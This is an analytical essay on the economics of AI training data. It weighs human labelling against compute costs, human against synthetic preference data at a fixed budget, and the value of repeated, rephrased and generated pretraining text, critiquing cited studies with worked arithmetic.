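Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that in 2024 data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the compute for training leading models. They added up the estimated revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the sum by the total compute cost of training top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

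Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that the denominator counts only the final training run of each model, leaving out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. The numerator includes everything the vendors billed in a year, including data for experiments, for abandoned models and for customers whose models are not on the list. This mismatch makes the ratio too high as a comparison of what the same models cost in data and compute. Leaving in-house data teams out of the numerator has the opposite effect. Kourabi and Patel also put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion, while Zhu and Kang quote Bloomberg's figure of about $870 million. Using the higher figure would raise the ratio to nearly 4.

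The ratio of data cost to compute cost depends heavily on which compute is counted, as a rough calculation shows. Scale and Surge together took in about $2.1 billion in 2024, using the lower figure for Scale. If they account for most of the numerator, all the final runs together cost about $0.7 billion. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the figure for 2025. OpenAI's 2025 spending would then be about $9.5 billion, more than 13 times the estimated cost of all the final runs on the 2024 list. Growth over one year explains part of the gap, but most of it must be compute that never went into a final run.

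This is why Barber and Denain can also be right that spending on environments is only a fraction of compute spending. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on human data and $10 billion on research compute, including $300 million on the final run of its main model. The data costs more than three times as much as the final run but only a tenth as much as all the research compute. Barber and Denain's comparison also covers only environments, which are just one kind of human data. But spending on all human data is still only a fraction of compute spending, since Depue's $7 billion for the whole market is a little over a third of the projected compute budget of OpenAI alone.

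The narrow ratio helps estimate the cost of repeating a known training recipe with newly purchased data. It is a poor guide to what limits a developer's progress, because the developer had to run many experiments to find that recipe. Zhu and Kang conclude that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trends continue. Their ratio cannot establish this, because an input's cost does not determine whether developers can get more of it. Even a cheap input can limit progress if nobody can supply more.

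Their growth figures are weaker still. They report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3, and they acknowledge that the first figure is largely due to Mercor. The factor of 88 can hardly describe the whole market, because it would put the 2023 total at about $24 million (one eighty-eighth of $2.1 billion). Sacra's *Invisible at $134M in revenue* estimates that Invisible alone, a much smaller vendor than Scale, took in $60 million that year. Perhaps the factor is an average of individual companies' growth rates, in which case a startup that began with almost no revenue would dominate it.

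Zhu and Kang also present two case studies. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of compute to train and used around 140,000 examples for RL. They assume that a human-made example would cost $100, which gives a data cost of $14 million, or 28 times the compute cost. This is a hypothetical replacement cost, and MiniMax did not report paying it. At $10 per example the ratio would be 2.8, and at about $3.60 the two costs would be equal. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they compare $360 of compute with 600 annotations at an estimated $60,000, again $100 each. Data costs 167 times as much as compute in this case, so it would remain the larger cost even if the assumed price were 100 times too high. But a model trained with so little compute is better evidence about small, specialised models than about frontier ones.

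### Text that developers did not pay for

These comparisons leave out most of the human work in a language model, because developers have collected most of their pretraining text from the web at almost no cost. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch. It compares this cost with the cost of training for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff.

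They deliberately chose low numbers. A writer produces 30 words a minute, which allows no time for thinking or research, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The cost per word is then

$3.85 / (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021

or about $150 for a novel of 70,000 words. Even so, the text would have cost more than the training for every model, usually by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. For GPT-4 the factor was about 300. For DeepSeek-V3 it was about 6,000. Several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion each. Of the ten organisations whose finances Kandpal and Raffel examined, three would have had to pay more than their annual revenue.

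They checked their method against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its 40 million words would cost $85,560 at their rates, but producing the 15th edition cost $32 million, excluding printing, which is nearly 400 times as much. The estimate is therefore far too low for carefully edited text. It is probably too high for much of the web, where people copy text or write it in passing and a developer might pay nothing to replace it.

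A replacement cost is also different from a market price. If developers had to pay for every word, they would buy less text, choose it more carefully and put more effort into methods that need less of it, rather than order the same trillions of words at 400 times the price. Kandpal and Raffel are mainly arguing that writers deserve compensation, and their estimate supports the claim that developers received an enormous amount of labour for free. It doesn't measure what the next useful document is worth to a developer. It does show why nobody could create a pretraining dataset the way vendors create RL tasks. Even at $100 per thousand words, far below the Britannica's cost per word, a trillion words would cost $100 billion.

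### Exclusivity, resale and distillation

The value of data to a buyer also depends on who else can use it. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment or task cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A simple explanation is that the vendor wants compensation for lost sales. Another copy costs it almost nothing to produce, so if it expects to sell to five developers, it should ask roughly five times the ordinary price for an exclusive deal. This is consistent with Sacra's count of eight model developers and large cloud companies that dominate spending. Inc. Russia reports that micro1 earns gross margins of 80–90% on data it can sell to several customers.

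Some of those customers are direct rivals of the first buyer. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* relays a Forbes investigation's finding that six large Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cautions that this figure covers all kinds of data services and that there is no separate estimate for RL environments. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers reportedly ask for the same products that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought because they can expect that data to work. They then avoid using compute to identify faulty environments. Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) argues that the US government could use existing law to stop these sales.

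An exclusive contract only partly protects the buyer. A vendor that cannot resell its replica of PowerPoint can still build a similar one for another customer, and it already knows which mistakes to avoid. ChinaTalk points out that Surge advertises environments built by the same experts who work for frontier developers.

Distillation lets a rival avoid buying from the vendor. A rival with access to a model that makes good slides can train on thousands of its slide decks without paying for the environment or the failed attempts behind them. But distillation may not transfer the whole skill. ChinaTalk argues that RL produces the last and hardest gains, though the evidence it cites is mixed. Mistral Large 4 made its main gains through RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from fine-tuning.

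Depue is more optimistic about paying for data and expects it to become a lasting advantage as developers build up private collections. He attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity largely to focused data work. He may be right about where those leads came from, but they may not last. Data products lose value as models improve, because a developer can eventually have a model produce the examples, or even the environment, instead of buying them.

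The value of exclusivity therefore depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Suppose a copy of a product costs $300,000 without exclusive rights and $1.35 million with them, and being the only developer with the resulting skill is worth $200,000 a month. The extra $1.05 million pays off only if the lead lasts more than about five months. If a rival could distil the skill within two months, the developer would be better off buying the non-exclusive copy.

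## Which buys more at a fixed budget, human or synthetic data?

The break-even rule compares the prices of human and synthetic examples, assuming they are equally good. If one kind improves a model more than the other, a developer also needs to know how much its model improves per dollar spent on each. The best evidence on this is about preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one marked.

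### Comparisons with equal numbers of labels

Earlier experiments compared equal numbers of human and synthetic examples. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the preference labels, as in *Constitutional AI*. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel existing sets of response pairs that humans had already labeled. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. The prompts and responses were the same in both cases, so the only difference was who had picked the better response.

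On summarization, human evaluators preferred the model trained with AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human labels. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and in direct comparisons the two methods were about even. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label costs about 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person.

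If AI labels are as useful as human labels and eleven times cheaper, the same budget buys eleven times as many, but the experiment doesn't show how much the extra labels would help. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would help much. In its tests on multilingual text classification, human and synthetic examples worked about equally well up to 100 examples. Beyond that, models trained on human data kept improving while those trained on synthetic data stagnated. A comparison at equal cost therefore depends on how soon adding synthetic data stops helping.

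### The same money for both

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead held the dollar budget fixed, which to their knowledge nobody had done before for preference data. They trained the base versions of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and tested how well they gave helpful answers and summarized Reddit posts.

The human data came from existing collections. The helpfulness data came mainly from HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistant responses according to written guidelines. The summarization data came from TL;DR, a set of human judgments on summaries. To make the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote conversations and posts in the voices of randomly chosen personas and produced two responses to each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then voted 32 times on which response was better, and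 the majority decided the label.

Every model was first fine-tuned on the preferred responses and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (change for preferred response − change for rejected response))

Each "change" is how much the log-probability of that response has risen since fine-tuning, σ converts a number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

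The researchers priced a human example at $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. A synthetic example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization. The same budget therefore bought very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
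| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers also tested budgets of $200 and $300, and added the $13,000 tier for human data because the smaller budgets bought too few human examples for meaningful training. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often another model, gpt-oss-20b, preferred the trained model's response to a reference response from the original human dataset. Each test used 2,048 prompts, and they ran every configuration twice with different samples.

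Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 88% at $400 to 79% at $1,000. The share of Olmo's responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5% over the same interval. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that further examples from one small generator and one judge add less and less new information.

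Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to the untrained baseline up to $1,000. At $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The researchers conclude that human data needs a budget about a hundred times larger to close the gap, but they tested nothing between $1,000 and $13,000 on this skill. If synthetic data needs $200 to $400 to approach its peak, human data caught up for Llama and Qwen at between 2.5 and 65 times that amount, so a factor of a hundred is too high an estimate of where the curves cross.

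On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% with no training to 20% with $300 of human data, and it took about 6,000 human examples, costing $7,800, to get back to 41%. At $15,600 it reached 53%, still well below what synthetic data had achieved for a few hundred dollars.

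The worst data in the experiment also came from people, so a developer can't assume that human data is good. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a Reddit comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but still scored higher. Training on SHP left all three models below their untrained baseline on helpfulness, and restricting the topics and removing pairs with close scores did not fix this. Reddit scores also reward humour and visibility, and a forum comment doesn't read like an assistant's answer. Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after correcting for response length.

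### Does a mixture work better?

Mixing human and synthetic data did worse than using the better source alone in nearly every case Banerjee and colleagues tested, and in some cases it did worse than either source alone. They spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, to test whether human data could supply quality while synthetic data supplied quantity. On summarization, Llama scored between 52% and 56% with the mixed data.

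Synthetic data made up a much larger share of the examples in these mixtures than of the budget. For helpfulness, a 95/5 split buys 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and even a 99/1 split buys more synthetic examples than human ones. Llama trained on synthetic data alone came close to its best summarization score with less than the $650 spent on synthetic data in the 95/5 split. Adding $12,350 of human data seems to have made the model worse. Perhaps it learned conflicting styles from the two sources, since the mixed summarization model's summaries averaged only 37 tokens, compared with 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data.

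Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, found the opposite on different tasks. They gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets for checking facts and answering questions from evidence. Replacing up to 90% of the human data reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it severely. Adding as few as 125 human examples to purely synthetic training data improved the models.

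Their tasks have correct answers, so a few reliable examples may correct a systematic error in the synthetic data, whereas models mostly learn a style from preference data. This is a guess, because the experiments also differ in their models and training methods. Both results are compatible with using a small amount of carefully chosen human data. Banerjee and colleagues did not test this but recommend it for future work. The overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many systems with AI feedback keep some human supervision to maintain the quality of that feedback.

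Ashok and May also found that it took about ten times as much synthetic data to match the gain from a little human data. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness, ten synthetic examples cost 10 cents and one human example costs $1.30, so synthetic data would still be about 13 times cheaper. Human data would be the better buy only if a human example cost less than ten times as much as a synthetic one, or if no amount of synthetic data could match the gain.

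### Checking cost far more than writing

The helpfulness dataset cost $1,068.23. Generating the conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost the other $1,052.67, or 98.5% of the total. For summarization, the judging share was even higher, at $2,111.78 of $2,124.42.

Judging cost more than generation for two reasons. The judge was larger than the generator and cost about seven times as much per output token. It also voted 32 times on each pair and wrote nearly 400 tokens per vote, for a total of 1.3 billion output tokens, compared with 24 million for the generator.

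Discarded conversations added little to the cost by comparison. The researchers generated 214,528 conversations and discarded about half for problems such as unusual length or repetitive phrasing, but generating the discarded half cost less than $8. They ran these filters before the judge, and judging everything would have roughly doubled the bill. A developer can afford to discard a lot of cheap text as long as it does so before the expensive check.

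Most of the votes were probably unnecessary. On average, 91.9% of the 32 votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the final majority, so a single random vote would have produced the same label about 92% of the time. With one vote per pair, the whole dataset would have cost about $48. The extra votes might still have been worth paying for, since about 8% of the labels would have been different without them, and several votes help to cancel a judge's tendency to favour whichever response it sees first. Lee and colleagues dealt with this bias by querying the judge only twice, once with each order. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes using more queries on items whose scores vary and fewer on items whose scores agree.

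The choice of judge matters even more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling one example costs at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Labels from three crowdworkers cost £0.41 (about $0.55) in total, so one worker's label was cheaper than GPT-5.2 Pro's.

Judging the helpfulness pairs in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2 Pro would have cost about $241,000, assuming the same number of tokens and the quoted price of $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. That is $2.29 per pair, more than the $1.30 they assumed for a human example. A single vote per pair would have cost about 7 cents. A change in judging alone can therefore eliminate the saving from synthetic data.

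Panels of compact judge models cost far less than panels of frontier models, but in *AsymmetryZero* (2026) they did not reach equivalent decisions. The paper compared panels of five judges that checked whether a response met a particular criterion. A frontier panel cost 6.4 cents per criterion and a compact one 0.19 cents, a saving of 97%. At these prices, checking 16 rollouts on a task with 50 criteria would cost about $51 with the frontier panel and $1.50 with the compact one. By comparison, DeepSeek spent about 61 cents in total on a group of 16.

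*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests a small model made for such decisions. The language models it was compared with cost 28 to 530 times as much on the same datasets. The paper's subtitle describes the small model as "Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places". If that holds, paying more for a general language model does little to remove the errors they share.

### How far the result applies

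Banerjee and colleagues started from base models, which ramble and often don't stop where they should. At their prices, $100 bought 76 human examples or more than 1,200 synthetic ones. With two passes over the data in batches of 16, 76 examples give only about ten updates in each stage of training, which is hardly enough to learn the format of an answer. Part of the early advantage of synthetic data therefore probably comes from having many examples of any reasonable kind. A developer whose model already follows instructions would gain much less from the extra examples.

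The budgets also cover only the data, not the compute used to train on it. At $1,000, training on the synthetic helpfulness examples takes about 127 times as many updates as training on the human ones. All the experiments together used about 9,650 GPU hours, or about $4,800 at an assumed 50 cents an hour for these older chips. That is more than the two synthetic datasets cost combined. The total covers many runs, not just the extra training for one synthetic dataset, but it is large enough that a full comparison should include training compute.

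The price of human data is another weak point. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied it between $1.00 and $1.60, but real prices vary far more. HelpSteer3's examples average more than 1,000 tokens, so comparing them is probably slow, and even five minutes of labelling costs nearly $4 at Surge AI's rates. Unusable work also raises the price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers' nominal price was $40.98 per 100 examples, but usable examples cost $93.33 per 100 because the researchers also had to pay for answers they discarded. Local students had a higher nominal price, $68.75, but cost less per usable example.

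Human labels cost much less when the task is very simple. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid 8.3 cents per label to have people classify TikTok comments. At that price, the 10,000 human examples in the top tier would have cost $830 rather than $13,000, and human data would have been competitive on helpfulness at a budget the researchers tested for both kinds of data. The lower price matters less for summarization, since even 12,000 human examples did not bring Qwen up to its synthetic score. Cheaper human data would help there only if a developer could buy many more examples and the extra examples kept improving the score.

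Using a model to judge quality may also have favoured synthetic data. A language model chose the preferred responses in the synthetic data, and another language model judged the results. The two came from different developers, but models may still share preferences that people do not. The researchers checked the judge against two members of their team on 50 comparisons per skill. On helpfulness, it agreed with one of them 72% of the time and the other 76%, and the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. The summarization result therefore relies on judgments that two people often made differently. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators throughout and found no advantage for AI labels on summarization.

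The experiment was also limited in scale, because the models were small and the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A stronger generator might raise the best performance that synthetic data can achieve, or a larger model might make better use of a few human examples. The experiment also can't separate the effect of better text from the effect of better labels, because the synthetic and human data differed in both.

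Finally, the synthetic data was not self-generated, because a separate, already fine-tuned model wrote it and a larger one labelled it. This was partly distillation, and the one-cent price leaves out what other organisations had spent on training those models. Lee and colleagues came closer to self-generated data in a smaller test. They used the same version of PaLM 2 as the starting model for helpful dialogue and as the judge that scored its responses during RL. Human evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

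*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) describes a reward model that learns first from human labels for 15% of the data and then from its own labels. The paper reports performance comparable to full human labelling at about 10 cents per example, instead of 67 cents. Human labels account for nearly all of the 10 cents and self-labelling compute for about 0.04 cents, so a developer could reduce the cost much further only by using fewer human labels.

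### Price gaps without a matched test of quality

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 3,800 human labels cost $316, while the same number from GPT-5.2 cost $4.10. With GPT-5.2, the researchers could label about 25,000 comments for $28. Many studies report how much money models save, but price comparisons don't show how well a classifier trained on the cheaper data performs.

For small datasets, the work of setting up models can make human labelling cheaper. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) suggests that below about 1,000 lines of lyrics, writing prompts and training models may take more effort than it saves. Above 10,000 lines, sending the easier lines to models and the rest to people would reduce labour costs by an estimated 70%. The paper's estimate for the fully manual method, A$87,500, looks too high. At its stated speed of 120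 lines an hour and wage of A$25 an hour, having three people label each of 42,000 lines would cost A$26,250. A$87,500 would pay for ten people to label every line.

The cost gap is much larger for test sets. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, used models to write test questions for 43 occupations. They estimate that this cost less than $1,000, while GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks written by professionals, cost at least $500,000. For GDPval, they multiplied the number of tasks by five reviews each, 109 minutes per review, and the average wage in each occupation to get $566,296, or about $430 per task. They have only low to medium confidence in this estimate, partly because the 109 minutes come from a different kind of review. It also leaves out the time spent writing the tasks, so the true cost was probably higher.

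However, Wan and colleagues themselves say that GDPval's data is better, because it tests tool use and finished products such as a legal brief. Model scores on the synthetic questions had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. The synthetic questions are therefore useful for roughly ranking models at a tiny fraction of the price, but they would miss many differences a developer might care about. Test sets also have a different purpose from training data, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model would learn from either set.

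Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware LLM Routing*, report a similar gap for data used to train a router, a small program that sends each question to the model with the best balance of cost and quality. GPT-4.1 generated 17,880 questions and answers for $14.34. The researchers estimate that manual work would have cost more than $6,000, although their inputs give about $5,930. They assume a wage of $30 per eight-hour day, which is far too low for questions that they say would challenge people with doctorates. At $50 an hour, the same work would cost about $79,000. The $14.34 excludes the cost of running the candidate models on every question and judging their answers, both of which are necessary to train the router.

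Liu and colleagues also compared quality. A router trained on the synthetic data scored 0.540 on their combined measure of cost and performance, and one trained on a "manually labeled" set scored 0.543. But a model had written the questions and answers in the manual set too, and people had only checked them. That set was much smaller, at 2,235 pairs, and the researchers did not match the budgets. Their result suggests that human checking added little for training a router. An occasional wrong answer does little harm there, because the router only has to learn which kinds of question each model handles well.

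## Can generated text stand in for the web in pretraining?

Kandpal and Raffel's estimates show that no developer could afford to pay people to write a pretraining dataset from scratch. A developer that runs short of free web text can train on the same text again or have a model generate more. Repeating text costs nothing beyond the training compute, so generating text is worth the extra expense only if the new text improves the model more than another pass over the original would.

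### How much human text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This effective stock includes only text good enough for training and allows for several passes over it. Allowing for repetition raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, so it corresponds to roughly 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens. The paper forecasts that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval).

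The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers size their models. For a fixed amount of training compute, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best results. At that ratio, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. But developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. If they used five times the usual amount of text, the stock would last until 2027.

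The forecast period has now begun, and public figures are still consistent with the forecast. Epoch AI reports that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year and that the largest contain tens of trillions of words. At that rate, a dataset of 30 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in under two years. Training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run 100 times larger would follow a little under three years after Grok 4's release in mid-2025, again in 2028.

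However, this is an extrapolation, and an earlier version of it was wrong. In 2022, the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised the prediction after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections and that models could train on the same text several times. No newer estimate seems to have replaced the one they published in 2024, since according to Data Stewards, the *AI Index Report 2026* still cites its range of 2026 to 2032. Developers have also started using substitutes before the stock runs out. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages.

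### What is a repeated token worth?

The first repetition is almost as good as new text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models for several epochs (an epoch is one pass over the data) and measured how many fresh tokens would have produced the same loss in a single pass. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They defined the value of a repeated token as

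value = (equivalent fresh tokens − distinct tokens) / repeated tokens

A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as fresh text, and 0 means that they are worthless. In a second epoch the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell with each further epoch, and the average over all repeated tokens reached one half after approximately

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

epochs. This gives about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Suppose a developer has a trillion distinct tokens and trains on them for five epochs, at which point the average repeat is worth half a fresh token. The four trillion repeated tokens then count as two trillion, so the developer pays to train on five trillion tokens and gets the benefit of three trillion.

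Too much repetition makes the model worse. With a billion distinct tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after about four. A larger model therefore reaches the limit after fewer repetitions unless the supply of text also grows. Code could also be repeated fewer times than prose. The exact thresholds may not hold for frontier models, because Chai and Xiong's models were far smaller and were trained without weight decay, a standard technique that reduces the damage from repetition.

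### Three ways to generate pretraining text

A developer can ask a model to write new textbook-like material on a list of topics, which is a form of distillation. Most of the compute goes to running the generator, which has to be large because the facts must come from it.

In rephrasing, the generator instead rewrites an existing web page as, for example, an encyclopedia article, a set of questions and answers, or a tutorial. The page supplies the facts, so the generator can be much smaller, but it has to process every page before it writes. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, compared the two methods by training models with 1 billion parameters on text that was half ordinary web text. The average benchmark score was 47.1% when the other half was textbook-like material from a generator with eight 7-billion-parameter components, 46.7% when it was plain summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter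 model, and 45.5% when it was a repeat of the web text. Much of the benefit of the textbook method therefore seems to come from packing information more densely.

The most elaborate method also trains the generator to write text that the model has not yet learned. This requires additional compute for an RL run, but the developer may then need less text.

### How much does generation add to the compute bill?

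Generating one token with a model of N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations. Training a model of M parameters on one token takes about 6M, because training also has to compute the updates. If a share s of the training tokens is generated and the model sees each of them once, generation takes up

2Ns / (2Ns + 6M)

of the total compute.

This estimate is too low for rephrasing, because the generator also has to read the source text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts 2N operations for each token the generator reads and 2N for each token it writes, so each rewritten token takes 4N if the rewrite is as long as the source. Rewrites are often shorter, which raises the compute per token written. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the source documents averaged 1,243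 tokens and the rephrased ones 708, or about 5.5N per token written. The table uses 4N.

| Generator | Model in training | Generated share of tokens | Share of compute, writing only | Share of compute, reading and writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 22 billion | 32% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 50% | 14% | 25% |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 50% | 59% | 74% |

The share of compute that goes to generation depends mostly on the size of the generator relative to the model being trained. Generation adds almost nothing to the total when a tiny model prepares text for a huge one, but it can take more compute than the training itself, as in the last row.

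### How small can the generator be?

For most kinds of rephrasing, a generator with about 1 to 3 billion parameters seems to be enough. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 models to turn web pages into mathematics problems with solutions. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on an equal mixture of this material and ordinary web text. The average benchmark score was 13.8 with a 270-million-parameter generator, 15.3 with 1 billion, and 14.8 with 27 billion. Random variation between runs could explain much of the gap between the last two scores, so the safest conclusion is that the extra size did not help. The pattern was similar when the trained model had 6.2 billion parameters. One prompt, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, did benefit from a 4-billion-parameter generator.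 *BeyondWeb* reports diminishing returns above about 3 billion parameters.

Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to generate FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. This took about 14,700 GPU hours, or roughly $29,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, took about 352,000 GPU hours, or $704,000. DatologyAI generated 8 trillion tokens for Trinity. That many tokens would cost about $480,000 at FinePhrase's cost per token, or $14 million at the earlier dataset's.

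A model that follows instructions more reliably does not always generate better training data. Qwen 3 included a problem and a complete solution in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while SmolLM2 included a complete solution in only 68% of its outputs, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with "Problem:". They also found that generated text worked better when mixed with web text than on its own. With generated tutorials, the score was 14.3 when half of the training text came from the web and 12.3 when none did. The web text mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense.

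According to *BeyondWeb*, a model with 8 billion parameters needed only 23 billion tokens of a mixture with 40% rephrased text to match 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset. This 7.7-fold speedup leaves out the compute for generation. If the generator also had 8 billion parameters, generation would add about 27% to the training compute, and the speedup would be about sixfold. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rephrasing, because DatologyAI, which sells this kind of data preparation, rephrased a high-quality selection of pages but used lightly filtered text as the baseline. A more controlled test in the same paper, which used the same 10 billion tokens of good web text throughout, gives stronger evidence that rephrasing itself helps. Repeating this text gave a score of 45.5%, while adding rephrased versions of the same documents gave 49.2%.

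Roberts and colleagues studied how much rephrased text a developer should use when web text is plentiful, counting the compute for generation as part of the budget. They trained many small models and fitted an equation that predicts loss from model size, number of tokens, and the share of rephrased text. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% at 10²² operations. They tested the prediction by training a 22-billion-parameter model, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. The mixture with 32% rephrased text did better than those with 0%, 50% or 100%.

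The best share rises because the generator's size is fixed, so it uses less compute relative to the model in training. The best share also depends on the subject. It reached 100% for mathematics and code, probably because SmolLM2, which wrote the rephrased text, had itself trained on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained. This part of the gain looks like distillation. But the 22-billion-parameter model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of web text better than SmolLM2 did, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, so the generator's ability did not set an upper limit on the model's.

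### A generator trained to fill the gaps

Yu and Xiong (2026) developed SynPro for a developer that has only a tenth of the text it would ideally use, and they describe it in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. The method has three steps:

1. Train the model on human text and generated versions of it until the loss stops improving.
2. Use RL to update a generator with about 1 billion parameters, so that its output suits the model's current gaps.
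3. Generate a new version of the whole corpus, add it to the training set, and return to the first step.

During RL, the generator earns a higher reward for text that is well written, faithful to the source document, and useful to the model. The measure of usefulness is

influence = loss on the generated text now − loss on it after training on a reference set

If training on the reference set makes a passage much easier to predict, the passage probably shares something with the reference set that the model hasn't learned. Yu and Xiong used FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, as the reference set.

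SynPro was compared with two baselines. One model was trained on the same human text until it stopped improving, and the other was trained on fresh human text with as many tokens as SynPro used in total. The figures are average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Model size | Human text available | Repetition | SynPro | Unlimited fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
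| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Yu and Xiong also convert each result into effective tokens, meaning the amount of fresh human text that would give the same accuracy in a single pass. SynPro yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. SynPro also beat fresh text at the two larger sizes, which is a little surprising. This may be partly because its generator writes questions and answers, which resemble the benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, fresh text was still clearly better at all three sizes.

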